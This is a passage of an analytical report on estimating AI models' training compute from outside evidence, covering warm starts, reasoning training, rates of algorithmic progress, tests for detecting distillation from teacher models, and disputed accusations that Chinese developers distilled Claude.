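Aₙ = Cₙ + α × Aₙ₋₁, where Cₙ = r × Cₙ₋₁

After many runs, A/C approaches r/(r − α). If r is 4.2, Barnett's figure for annual growth in compute, and nothing is lost between models (α = 1), this limit is about 1.3.

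| Year | Compute used, C | Adjusted compute, A | A/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 17.6 | 22.8 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 74.1 | 96.9 | 1.31 |

Better training methods reduce the benefit of starting from an existing model further, because redoing old work takes less compute. If methods and budgets together multiply effective compute by 10.5 each year, the ratio is only 1.1.

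Barnett argues that reusing the weights themselves can do harm because it ties the developer to an old design. Suppose a developer who keeps the old weights gets only a fraction β of the benefit of new methods and new compute. At growth of 10.5 times a year, starting again is better unless β exceeds about 0.90. *Less is More* (2025) reports another reason older weights can be a poor starting point, which is that fine-tuning a specialist model for longer can make it better at its own task but worse as an ingredient in a combined model.

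The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on each run being several times larger than the one before. If budgets grew only as fast as chips improved, by a factor of about 1.3 a year, Barnett's ratio would be 4.1. The ratio also rises if companies release models more often. If a budget grows by a factor of 4.2 a year but the company builds on its previous model every three months, each run is only 1.43 times the size of the last, and with α = 1 the ratio approaches 3.3.

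Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its 2026 model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. As Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor continued pre-training on a code-heavy mix of data and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. A Cursor vice president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total training compute, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

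If the base model's compute counts in full, A/C for Composer 2 is 1 divided by 0.75, or 1.33, almost exactly Barnett's figure. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights, and *Model Drop* (2026) gives Cursor's share of its compute as 85%, which lowers the ratio to 1.18. Both shares are rounded and come from the developer's side. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot confirms the base model and mentions "high-compute RL training", but gives no number.

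These ratios are also calculated as if every operation were equally useful, although Cursor focused its training on coding. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. An examiner who estimated the model's training compute from coding scores alone could be wrong by much more than a factor of 1.18.

Barnett's argument is about companies that use more compute on the new run than on everything before it. If a company downloads a large model and adds 1% to its compute, the total is 101 times what the company added, and for an exact copy this ratio has no limit. A small correction may therefore be enough for a leading developer's largest new model, but an examiner who doesn't know how a model began can't assume so.

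### Reasoning training as a cheap addition

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve an existing model's reasoning for a small amount of extra compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model set to produce long reasoning before answering. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training.

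The scores are measurements, but the compute figure is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not published it. Epoch AI describes even the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o as a best guess. Some of the improvement comes from longer thinking, which uses compute when the model answers, not during training.

Spending that compute on more pre-training would have helped much less. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate from the Chinchilla results that 14.4% more training compute lowers the loss by about 2%. An examiner who used a curve calibrated on models without reasoning training would therefore greatly overestimate the compute. On the invented benchmark curve used earlier, going from 48% to 77% multiplies the compute estimate by 7.2. If the starting model's estimate was right and the real increase in compute was below 10%, the new estimate would be at least 6.5 times too high, even if it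 is meant to cover the whole lineage. To avoid this error, the examiner needs reference models that have had similar reasoning training.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented, because the company has published how it trained both this model and its base, DeepSeek-V3. Over about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used one fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

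That fraction is also an outside estimate, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* derives as follows:

1. **Pre-training.** V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. **Generated text.** Epoch AI assumed that each of the 8,000 steps used 1,024 questions, with 64 answers to each and about 4,000 tokens per answer. That makes about 2.1 trillion tokens.
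3. **Cost per token.** Generating a token with this model takes about 4 FLOP per active parameter instead of the usual 2, because comparing it with earlier tokens is unusually expensive. Learning from the token adds another 4.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** Multiplying the tokens by 37 billion parameters and by 8 gives about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the pre-training figure.

The numbers of questions and answers came from an earlier DeepSeek project, and Epoch AI called them the largest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek later disclosed the actual chip time, which was 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips for R1-Zero, according to *DeepSeek R1*, a summary of the company's published details. Epoch AI had calculated 2.66 million hours for V3's pre-training, so the reinforcement learning took less than 4% as much chip time.

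The disclosed hours are hard to reconcile with the estimate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took one fifth as much compute as pre-training. To perform 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, each chip would have to sustain 1.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, more than the peak speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ that Epoch AI assumed. Denain and Wu assume that an H800 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ at ordinary precision and that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of it. On those assumptions, R1-Zero took between 1.8 × 10²² and 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 0.6% to 2.4% of the pre-training compute. The estimate of one fifth would then be 8 to 34 times too high.

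With this correction, the warm start appears to save even more compute. Suppose an examiner correctly estimates the total compute behind R1-Zero at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but attributes all of it to a final run that actually started from V3's finished weights. The estimate for that run is then too high by a factor of about 6 using Epoch AI's figure for the reinforcement learning, or by a factor of about 40 to 170 using the range based on disclosed chip time. Because DeepSeek trained both models, one could equally count pre-training as part of R1-Zero's own run, which would remove the error. That is less reasonable when one company starts from another's weights, as Cursor did.

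DeepSeek trained R1, the model it released for general use, on text from earlier reinforcement learning but did not reuse the weights. It first used reinforcement learning to produce a model that reasoned well, collected about 600,000 of that model's worked solutions, and added 200,000 other examples. It then fine-tuned the V3 base model on this text. At about 8,000 tokens per example and two passes, Epoch AI's figures imply that the fine-tuning took about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of V3's pre-training compute. A final stage of reinforcement learning followed. As with other synthetic data, the compute used to produce the text counts toward R1's lineage.

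CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that DeepSeek trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 H800 chips. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, which matches the disclosed figure for the R1 stage. The $294,000 covers R1-Zero, R1 and the creation of training examples, at $2 per chip-hour. It excludes V3's pre-training, which would cost about $5.3 million at the same rate.

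The compute used for reasoning training may not stay this small. Epoch AI found that developers had been increasing it tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four to five times a year. Cursor already used three times as much compute to train Composer 2 as had gone into the base model, although Cursor's training included continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning.

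## How quickly do better methods turn an estimate into an overestimate?

Counting a model's whole lineage includes the compute used to train a teacher or an earlier model, but it can't correct for a better training recipe. If the developer's recipe is better than the reference recipe, the estimate is too high for both the final run and the whole lineage.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a formula that shows how large this error can become. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and related a model's capability to its training compute:

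capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises for a given proportional increase in compute, and b measures the quality of the recipe, including the data. An examiner solves the formula for compute, using the reference models' value of b. If the developer's b is higher by Δb, the estimate is too high by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues put k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A year of progress at that rate would make the estimate too high by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

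The weak point is the value of k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from three Llama families of four models each, because the recipe stays the same within a family. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a yearly factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the yearly factor could be anything from 1 to 50.

### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

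Progress at the frontier is the capability that better methods add to the most capable models at a given amount of compute. It is hard to measure because nobody has trained models using the old methods with today's compute, so we don't know how well they would have done. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match the capability of an earlier model. Researchers can measure it with just release dates, test scores and compute figures.

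Catch-up can be faster, partly because later developers can train on the output of the model they are catching up with. The catch-up rate is also the one that matters for most forensic estimates, since most models are no more capable than the best reference models. The examiner has to extend the curve beyond every reference model only for a record-setting model.

The best-known high estimate of catch-up progress is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Scher combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level he studied, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to the logarithm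 of their compute against their release dates. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

Scher averaged the slopes, weighting each level by his own judgment, and got a 57-fold fall per year, rounded to 60. The median slope is a 16-fold fall. The mean is much higher mainly because the slope at the 45-point level is about 30,000-fold per year. Without that level, the weighted mean would be about 25-fold. For the following year, Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

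Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. He thought their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16 and the mean fell to 44. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he thought the drop in the mean was large for removing only two models.

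Shah's objection to the spread of the results is harder to answer. When Scher used only the most reliable compute figures, the yearly factors for different levels ranged from 1.15 to more than 19,000. Shah took this as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher replied that the spread meant only that nobody should trust a particular number, and that even the lower results were mostly above the factor of 3 he had previously believed.

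Shah also gave reasons why the method would overstate progress. Developers of newer models are more likely to have trained them with the benchmarks in mind, test questions leak into training data over time, and reasoning models owe part of their scores to compute they use when answering. These are good reasons to doubt that methods improved 60-fold. But an examiner who relies on the same benchmarks would wrongly attribute all of these gains to training compute, so the inflated rate may be the right one for correcting a benchmark curve.

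Scher and Shah ended up with similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, had reached a score of about 65 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute used to train a model to that level would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, and agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

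### Why the estimates disagree

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that covers pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives about 3.5, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6.

Anson Ho, who worked on several of these estimates, reviewed them for Epoch AI in February 2026 and found problems with all of them. Few models have both a reliable compute figure and scores on benchmarks that stay useful for long. Too little is known about post-training compute to measure progress there properly. The 2024 paper also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make its estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. Ho's best guess for all training is a factor of 10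 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

One of Ho's examples shows how comparing models from different developers can distort an estimate of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute. Over a year, that rate would cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The comparison actually measures the gap in efficiency between two companies. This gap also matters to an examiner, because even a curve fitted last month can be wrong by a factor of five if the reference models came from the less efficient company.

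The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of reference models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares modern Transformers with LSTMs, which researchers commonly used for language before 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. A developer who trained a larger Transformer every year and changed nothing else would therefore appear to be improving their methods when measured against LSTMs.

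Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold saving in compute relative to LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, better balance between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed a factor of only about 2.6. An examiner whose reference models are well-balanced Transformers has already included the two largest gains, so those gains cause no further drift in the estimate.

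This offers little reassurance because the study's largest network had 29 million parameters, and its total leaves out better data and post-training. Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the recent progress.

### How fast an old estimate goes wrong

Suppose an examiner uses a curve fitted some time ago to estimate that a new model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table shows how much compute an equally capable model might have needed if its developer had kept up with the best methods.

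| Fall in compute per year | Curve 6 months old | 1 year old | 2 years old | Time until the estimate is 3 times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |
| 10 times | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 6 months |
| 16 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | 3.9 × 10²² | 5 months |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 3 months |

The figures in the lower right of the table are hard to believe. Hoffmann and colleagues put compute-optimal training of a model with 10 billion parameters at 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, and the table's 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP is less than a quarter of that. Many of Scher's lines cover less than a year, so they are poor evidence that a rate of 60 could last for two years.

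Scher's rates also describe the model trained with the least compute at each level, not a typical one. A developer who uses ordinary methods may have needed much more compute than the table's figures, so the correction is too large for a point estimate. A lower bound should still use the model trained with the least compute, because it has to hold for the most efficient developer as well.

### Did lineage compute fall too?

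Some of the measured progress may come from distillation. Epoch AI notes that people typically count only the small model's training compute, so compute saved through distillation looks like an improvement in methods.

Suppose the final-run compute needed to reach some capability level fell 16-fold in a year, with better recipes and teacher models each accounting for a factor of 4. An estimate of 10²⁵ must then be lowered to about 6 × 10²³ for the final run, but only to 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the whole lineage, which includes the teachers' compute. The final-run estimate must fall 16-fold whatever the split, while the lineage estimate would need no correction if teachers explained the whole fall and a 16-fold correction if better recipes did.

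Scher deliberately kept distilled models in the data. Developers will keep using existing models to train new ones, so including distilled models makes sense for predicting who will soon be able to afford a given capability. But because they are included, his rate can't be used directly to correct a lineage estimate.

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the popular figures mix up several different trends. He attributes the falling cost of running a model of given quality mainly to distillation, because small models improve as their teachers do. As for training, he thinks that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer and well-chosen training settings, have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He thinks better data, including text written by larger models, must also have helped, but he does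 not know by how much.

As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes, who says he is no expert, guesses that the 600-fold saving consists of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the chips better, 5 from learning algorithms and 8 from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40 over the seven years, which is only about 1.7 times a year.

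Ho and colleagues offer some evidence that recipes have improved faster than this. They get a factor of 6 when they leave out models known to be distilled and 5 when they include them, so distillation does not seem to explain the result. But they measured progress among the most capable models, while distillation mostly produces smaller ones. They also could not always tell which models were distilled, and they suspect that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

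The distillation experiments described earlier also suggest that teachers can't explain all of the 16-fold yearly fall. Savings in pre-training were mostly two to four times, and they did not keep growing as the teacher improved. But the experiments did not test training on solutions written by reasoning models, which may save much more on the benchmarks that Scher used.

Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute and scored higher. But Alibaba fine-tuned its small Qwen3 models, including this one, with the help of a teacher model that had either 32 or 235 billion parameters. The larger teacher uses 22 billion parameters for each token, and the student uses 3 billion. If both trained on the same number of tokens, pre-training that teacher took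 about seven times as much compute as pre-training the student. Together they took more than 80% as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B, so most of the saving disappears.

But Scher also found that the two models were already close in ability before post-training, when the student had not yet learned from this teacher. Most of the tenfold saving in compute therefore seems to come from pre-training. Unless the pre-training text depended heavily on earlier models, the base model really did take much less compute, even counting the models in its lineage.

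Meta has reported a similar saving from changes in architecture, optimisation and data curation. According to Fortune (2026), the company says its Muse Spark recipe can match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If a model trained this way matched Maverick, an examiner who used Maverick as the reference would overestimate the model's compute by a factor of more than ten.

Lineage compute has probably fallen, but more slowly than final-run compute. Byrnes's breakdown and the estimate by Ho and colleagues suggest that it falls by a factor of between 1.7 and 6 each year. After a year, an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP for the lineage would have to drop to between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

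### Skills improve faster than memory

An examiner might reduce this drift by choosing a test on which better methods help less. Research on how much capability fits into each parameter suggests such tests exist.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same performance. They estimated the effective sizes of 29 open models from a curve fitted to their own small reference models. The highest density doubled every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, matched its performance with 35% of the parameters. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025), a later version of the study with 51 models put the doubling time at 3.5 months. At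 that rate, density rises nearly 11-fold in a year.

A model's density can rise without any saving in compute. Xiao and colleagues assume the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it for longer. With the re-fitted constants used earlier, Llama 3 8B has the same predicted loss as a model with 23 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens. Its density is therefore about 2.9, even though training it took five times as much compute as the larger model would need.

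The Densing Law is based on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Li tested whether it also holds for the obscure facts used to estimate model size. He fitted the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to both size and release date. If the law held for these facts, scores at a fixed model size would rise by about 1.29 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so it may be zero.

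Other benchmarks show the same contrast. At a fixed model size, scores rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond and by 0.6 on MMLU. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose by 0.03, although that figure comes from only ten models. Li's explanation is that a better method can fit a general skill into fewer parameters, but a model has to store each unrelated fact separately.

The Densing Law may still hold for the benchmarks on which Xiao and colleagues tested it. Storage may also have improved more than the scores show, because newer models may refuse more questions, which would lower their scores. But the measured drift is small. On Li's fit, a gain of 0.13 points a month would make a size estimate about 1.3 times too high after a year, and a gain at the top of the interval would make it 1.8 times too high.

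### Would recall give a steadier bound?

Recall of rare facts is a steadier basis for estimating a model's size. But total size isn't enough to work out how many parameters the model uses for each token or how many tokens it trained on. Developers can reduce both without changing how many facts each parameter can store.

For example, a developer who wants a model to know many obscure facts could choose text that is dense in facts and leave out repetitive web pages. Li's finding concerns how many facts a model of a given size knows, not how much training it took to learn them. To use recall to bound compute, someone would have to fit recall scores to compute and release date, as Li fitted them to size. If release date then made no difference, the bound would be much less likely to become outdated.

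Recall of rare facts could still serve as a check on other evidence. If a model scores very well on mathematics but poorly on rare facts for its apparent size, a compute estimate based on the mathematics scores is probably too high, whether the cause is a better training recipe, reasoning training or training on another model's outputs.

### Recalibration

An examiner can correct for drift by refitting the curve with newer models. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, the examiner would have to do this about every six months to keep the resulting error below a factor of 3. To give a lower bound, the new curve should follow the most efficient models, because a curve through the average would overestimate some developers' compute from the start.

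The curve should also match the model's age. An examiner who judges a 2024 model with a 2026 curve will greatly underestimate its compute, because its developer didn't have the newer methods. The training date may be secret, but training cannot have finished after release. A curve from the release date is therefore a cautious choice if it reflects the best methods that existed then.

The examiner may not know what those methods were. Companies with the best methods often keep their methods and compute figures private, so the reference models come largely from developers who publish. Estimating the missing figures from benchmark scores would not help, because those estimates depend on assumptions about the training methods.

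An examiner could lower the bound to allow for this. If a company may be six months ahead of published methods and compute needs fall tenfold a year, the bound has to be divided by about 3. If the curve is also six months old, the bound has to be divided by 10 in total, so an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP supports a lower bound of only 10²⁴ FLOP.

Combining the savings that developers announce would not give a reliable allowance either. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements together and found a combined saving of 7.9 times relative to an LSTM, whereas multiplying the savings measured one at a time had predicted 21.7 times. An allowance calculated that way would probably be too large for the announced improvements, but would omit any that a developer had kept secret.

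## Can an examiner tell that a teacher or an earlier model was used?

If an examiner could rule out both a teacher and a warm start from an earlier model, they would only have to lower the compute estimate to allow for better training methods. The lowered estimate could then serve as a lower bound on the compute used in the final run.

To rule out an earlier model, the examiner needs a test whose negative results are reliable. Most of the research has instead aimed to catch developers who copy someone else's model, and for that, reliable positive results matter more.

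### Comparing a student with possible teachers

A student model trained to imitate a teacher should respond more like that teacher than like other models. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* to build a test for an examiner who has the student's weights and API access to the candidate teachers. Because the examiner has no training images, the method for image classifiers trains a separate network to generate images that the student classifies with confidence. The method then runs the student and every candidate on these images and picks the candidate whose outputs are closest to the student's.

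With four candidates and 100 generated images, the method identified the right teacher for 87% to 89% of students trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the larger ImageNet collection, with three candidates, it was right for 75% to 79% of students. A version for models that generate images from text made no errors on ten public models once it had 50 images from each.

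Picking the most likely candidate identifies the teacher only if the teacher is among the candidates. To rule out a teacher, the examiner needs a yes-or-no test of whether two models are related. Shi and colleagues report one such experiment, in which they paired each of the ten image generators with its real teacher and with two other models. At best, 86% of the verdicts were right. Always answering "no" would have been right 67% of the time, because 20 of the 30 pairs were unrelated.

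The test also works only if the teacher strongly influenced the student. A developer who distils a classifier can choose how much weight to give the teacher's outputs against the true labels. When the teacher's weight was below one half, the student could be as close to an unrelated network of the same design as to its own teacher, and the method failed. Shi and colleagues did not test language models.

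### Measuring the change since an earlier checkpoint

For language models, the obvious test is to see which candidate teacher's text the student predicts best. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, tried this on 19 students whose teachers they knew. The test picked the right teacher out of four for only two students, which is worse than guessing. It can fail because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict.

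Their solution is to add a reference checkpoint, an earlier version of the same model, ideally from before it had any contact with the teacher. For each piece of a candidate's text, they calculate

score = reference checkpoint's loss − student's loss

The difference between the checkpoint's loss and the student's loss measures how much better the student has become at predicting a candidate's text since the checkpoint. If a text is easy for every model, both losses are low and the difference is small. Suppose the checkpoint has a loss of 0.90 on text from model A and 0.60 on text from model B, while the student has losses of 0.70 and 0.55. Model A is the more likely teacher because the student has improved by 0.20 on A's text and only 0.05 on B's, even though it still predicts B's text better.

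Rawat and colleagues made their own student models by fine-tuning four small models on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept those that improved. With the checkpoint, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. They also tested seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and the method correctly picked it from ten candidates for all seven.

In a test on one small student, the method could identify each of the three teachers after 32 training examples. So few examples could not have replaced any noticeable amount of pre-training. An examiner therefore can't tell from a positive result whether the teacher saved 1% of the compute or 90%.

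The yes-or-no version of the test was less accurate. It reports distillation only if the same candidate teacher leads on two separate sets of questions and its lead over the runner-up is clearly above a threshold on both. This version detected the teacher for 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out long reasoning before it answers.

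To measure false alarms, Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list of candidates. The test raised no false alarms when they set the threshold using other students of the same teacher. When they set it using only other teachers, the test gave a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students. An examiner with an unfamiliar model is likely to be in the second situation.

The method also depends on having the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven public models. OpenAI's API gives only a summary of its models' reasoning, so the method is likely to be weak when one of those models is the teacher.

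A suitable checkpoint can also be hard to find. For students built on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B and taught by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the method was right every time with that version as the reference but wrong every time with the base version. GPT-OSS itself has no closely related earlier model. Rawat and colleagues used the much older GPT-2 XL as one reference for it and called their conclusion highly uncertain.

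The choice of checkpoint is a more serious problem for a lower bound on compute. Suppose a developer distils a base model from a teacher during pre-training and then fine-tunes it without one. If the examiner uses the base model as the reference, the teacher has influenced both versions, and subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the evidence. The test covers only training after the checkpoint, but most of a typical model's compute goes into pre-training.

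### Applying the test to models with unknown histories

Rawat and colleagues also examined models whose developers have not fully disclosed their training methods. For Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, they used a November 2024 preview as the reference, and DeepSeek-R1 was the leading candidate for a teacher by a wide margin. The release dates are consistent with this, since R1 came out in January 2025 and the final QwQ-32B in March. If R1 was a teacher, QwQ-32B's lineage compute includes the compute used to train R1.

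For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. A separate clue points to o1, which uses unusual characters more often than other models. Students of o1 predict its text better when these characters are intact than when plain codes replace them. The difference in loss was 0.06 to 0.07 for four students that Rawat and colleagues trained on o1's output, and 0.94 for R1.

The difference is more than ten times as large as in known students of o1, and it is hard to interpret. It may partly reflect the choice of reference, an older and much smaller DeepSeek model. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. The researchers present all these cases as preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

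### Mistakes in common

Li's test needs only API access to two models. The examiner asks both models 400 of the hard factual questions described earlier, sets aside any that either model refused or answered correctly, and calculates the share of the rest on which the two gave the same wrong answer. Two unrelated models that don't know when an obscure museum opened may both guess, but they will rarely guess the same year.

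Models from different companies gave the same wrong answer 2% of the time on average, and the median was zero. Li treats a share of 30% or more as a sign of shared weights if the models also know many of the same facts, 10% to 30% as a sign of a common lineage, and anything lower as a sign of separate training. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro matched on 56%, which suggests they have the same weights. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 matched on 23%, as one would expect if the company had continued to train the same base model.

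Li gives no error rate because the true histories of closed models are secret. Many of the verdicts also depend on a handful of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 matched on two of 15 shared errors (13%), and with one match fewer they would have counted as separately trained. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 matched on none of 15, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 18%, well inside the range for a common lineage. Ruling out a rate of 10% at the same confidence would take 29 shared errors with no matches.

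Even with enough questions, the test would leave two ambiguities that matter for compute. A common lineage can mean that one model started from the other's weights or that it learned from the other's outputs, and starting from existing weights can save far more compute than learning from outputs. A low score is also ambiguous. Every step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scored below 10%, which fits separate training runs, but Li notes that a heavily modified older base could give the same result.

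Two models sometimes score high even when they are unlikely to share weights. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to 8 of 21 questions (38%). Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba 36% to 50% of the time, and Li suspects that Baidu trained it on text from a mixture of models. Two models might also have learned the same mistake from the same web page. A few high scores could be chance, since there are about 14,000 pairs of models from different companies to compare.

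### If the tests find nothing

| Test | What the examiner needs | Accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The student's weights and API access to each candidate teacher | 86% at best, on image generators |
| Rawat and colleagues | The probabilities that the student and an earlier checkpoint give to text from each candidate | Detected 13 of 19 teachers, with 0 to 5 false alarms in 19 trials |
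| Li | API access to both models | Unknown |

All three tests compare the model with particular other models, so they can find a teacher or ancestor only if the examiner included it in the comparison. When Rawat and colleagues tested the seven students of DeepSeek-R1, they detected distillation in six with R1 among the candidates and in none without it. The second result was correct in that none of the remaining candidates was the teacher, but all seven models did have one.

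Outsiders may have had no way to include the missing teacher, because a company can train a large model, use it only to teach smaller ones and never release it.

A negative result proves little even when the teacher is on the list, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose half of all models like the one under examination had a teacher. If the test by Rawat and colleagues detects 13 out of 19 cases and never raises a false alarm, a negative result lowers the chance that the model had a teacher from 50% to 24%. If it detects only one in seven, as with the students of Llama 3.3 70B, the chance falls only to 46%. If the teacher is not on the list, the chance stays at 50%.

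An examiner who wants a bound that holds 95% of the time therefore can't rely on these tests to rule out a teacher. A positive result is more useful, despite the false alarms. It gives the examiner reason not to treat the estimate as a lower bound on final-run compute, and it identifies a model whose training belongs in the lineage.

### Anthropic's accusations and the evidence behind them

A company that sells access to a teacher can also look for evidence in its records of who used the model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

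Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, information attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic does not report testing the finished models' weights or answers.

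If these records are accurate, they are strong evidence that the three companies collected Claude's outputs. They are weaker evidence about training, because Anthropic could not see which outputs a company kept or how it used them. Some requests were for Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, so not all of the exchanges were text for a student model to imitate. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and holds the records.

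Claude's outputs probably could not have replaced much ordinary pre-training text. If we assume that each of MiniMax's exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, the total would be 65 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 8B. But a small amount of well-chosen text can raise benchmark scores a great deal, as with DeepSeek's R1, so an estimate based on coding or reasoning scores could be far too high.

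Anthropic, which supports American export controls on chips, similarly argues that people are wrong to take these companies' rapid progress as evidence that the controls have failed. It says much of that progress came from American models, but its figures do not show how much came from Claude.

The dispute grew in July 2026. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July. Several AI experts also objected that the officials had offered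 no evidence.

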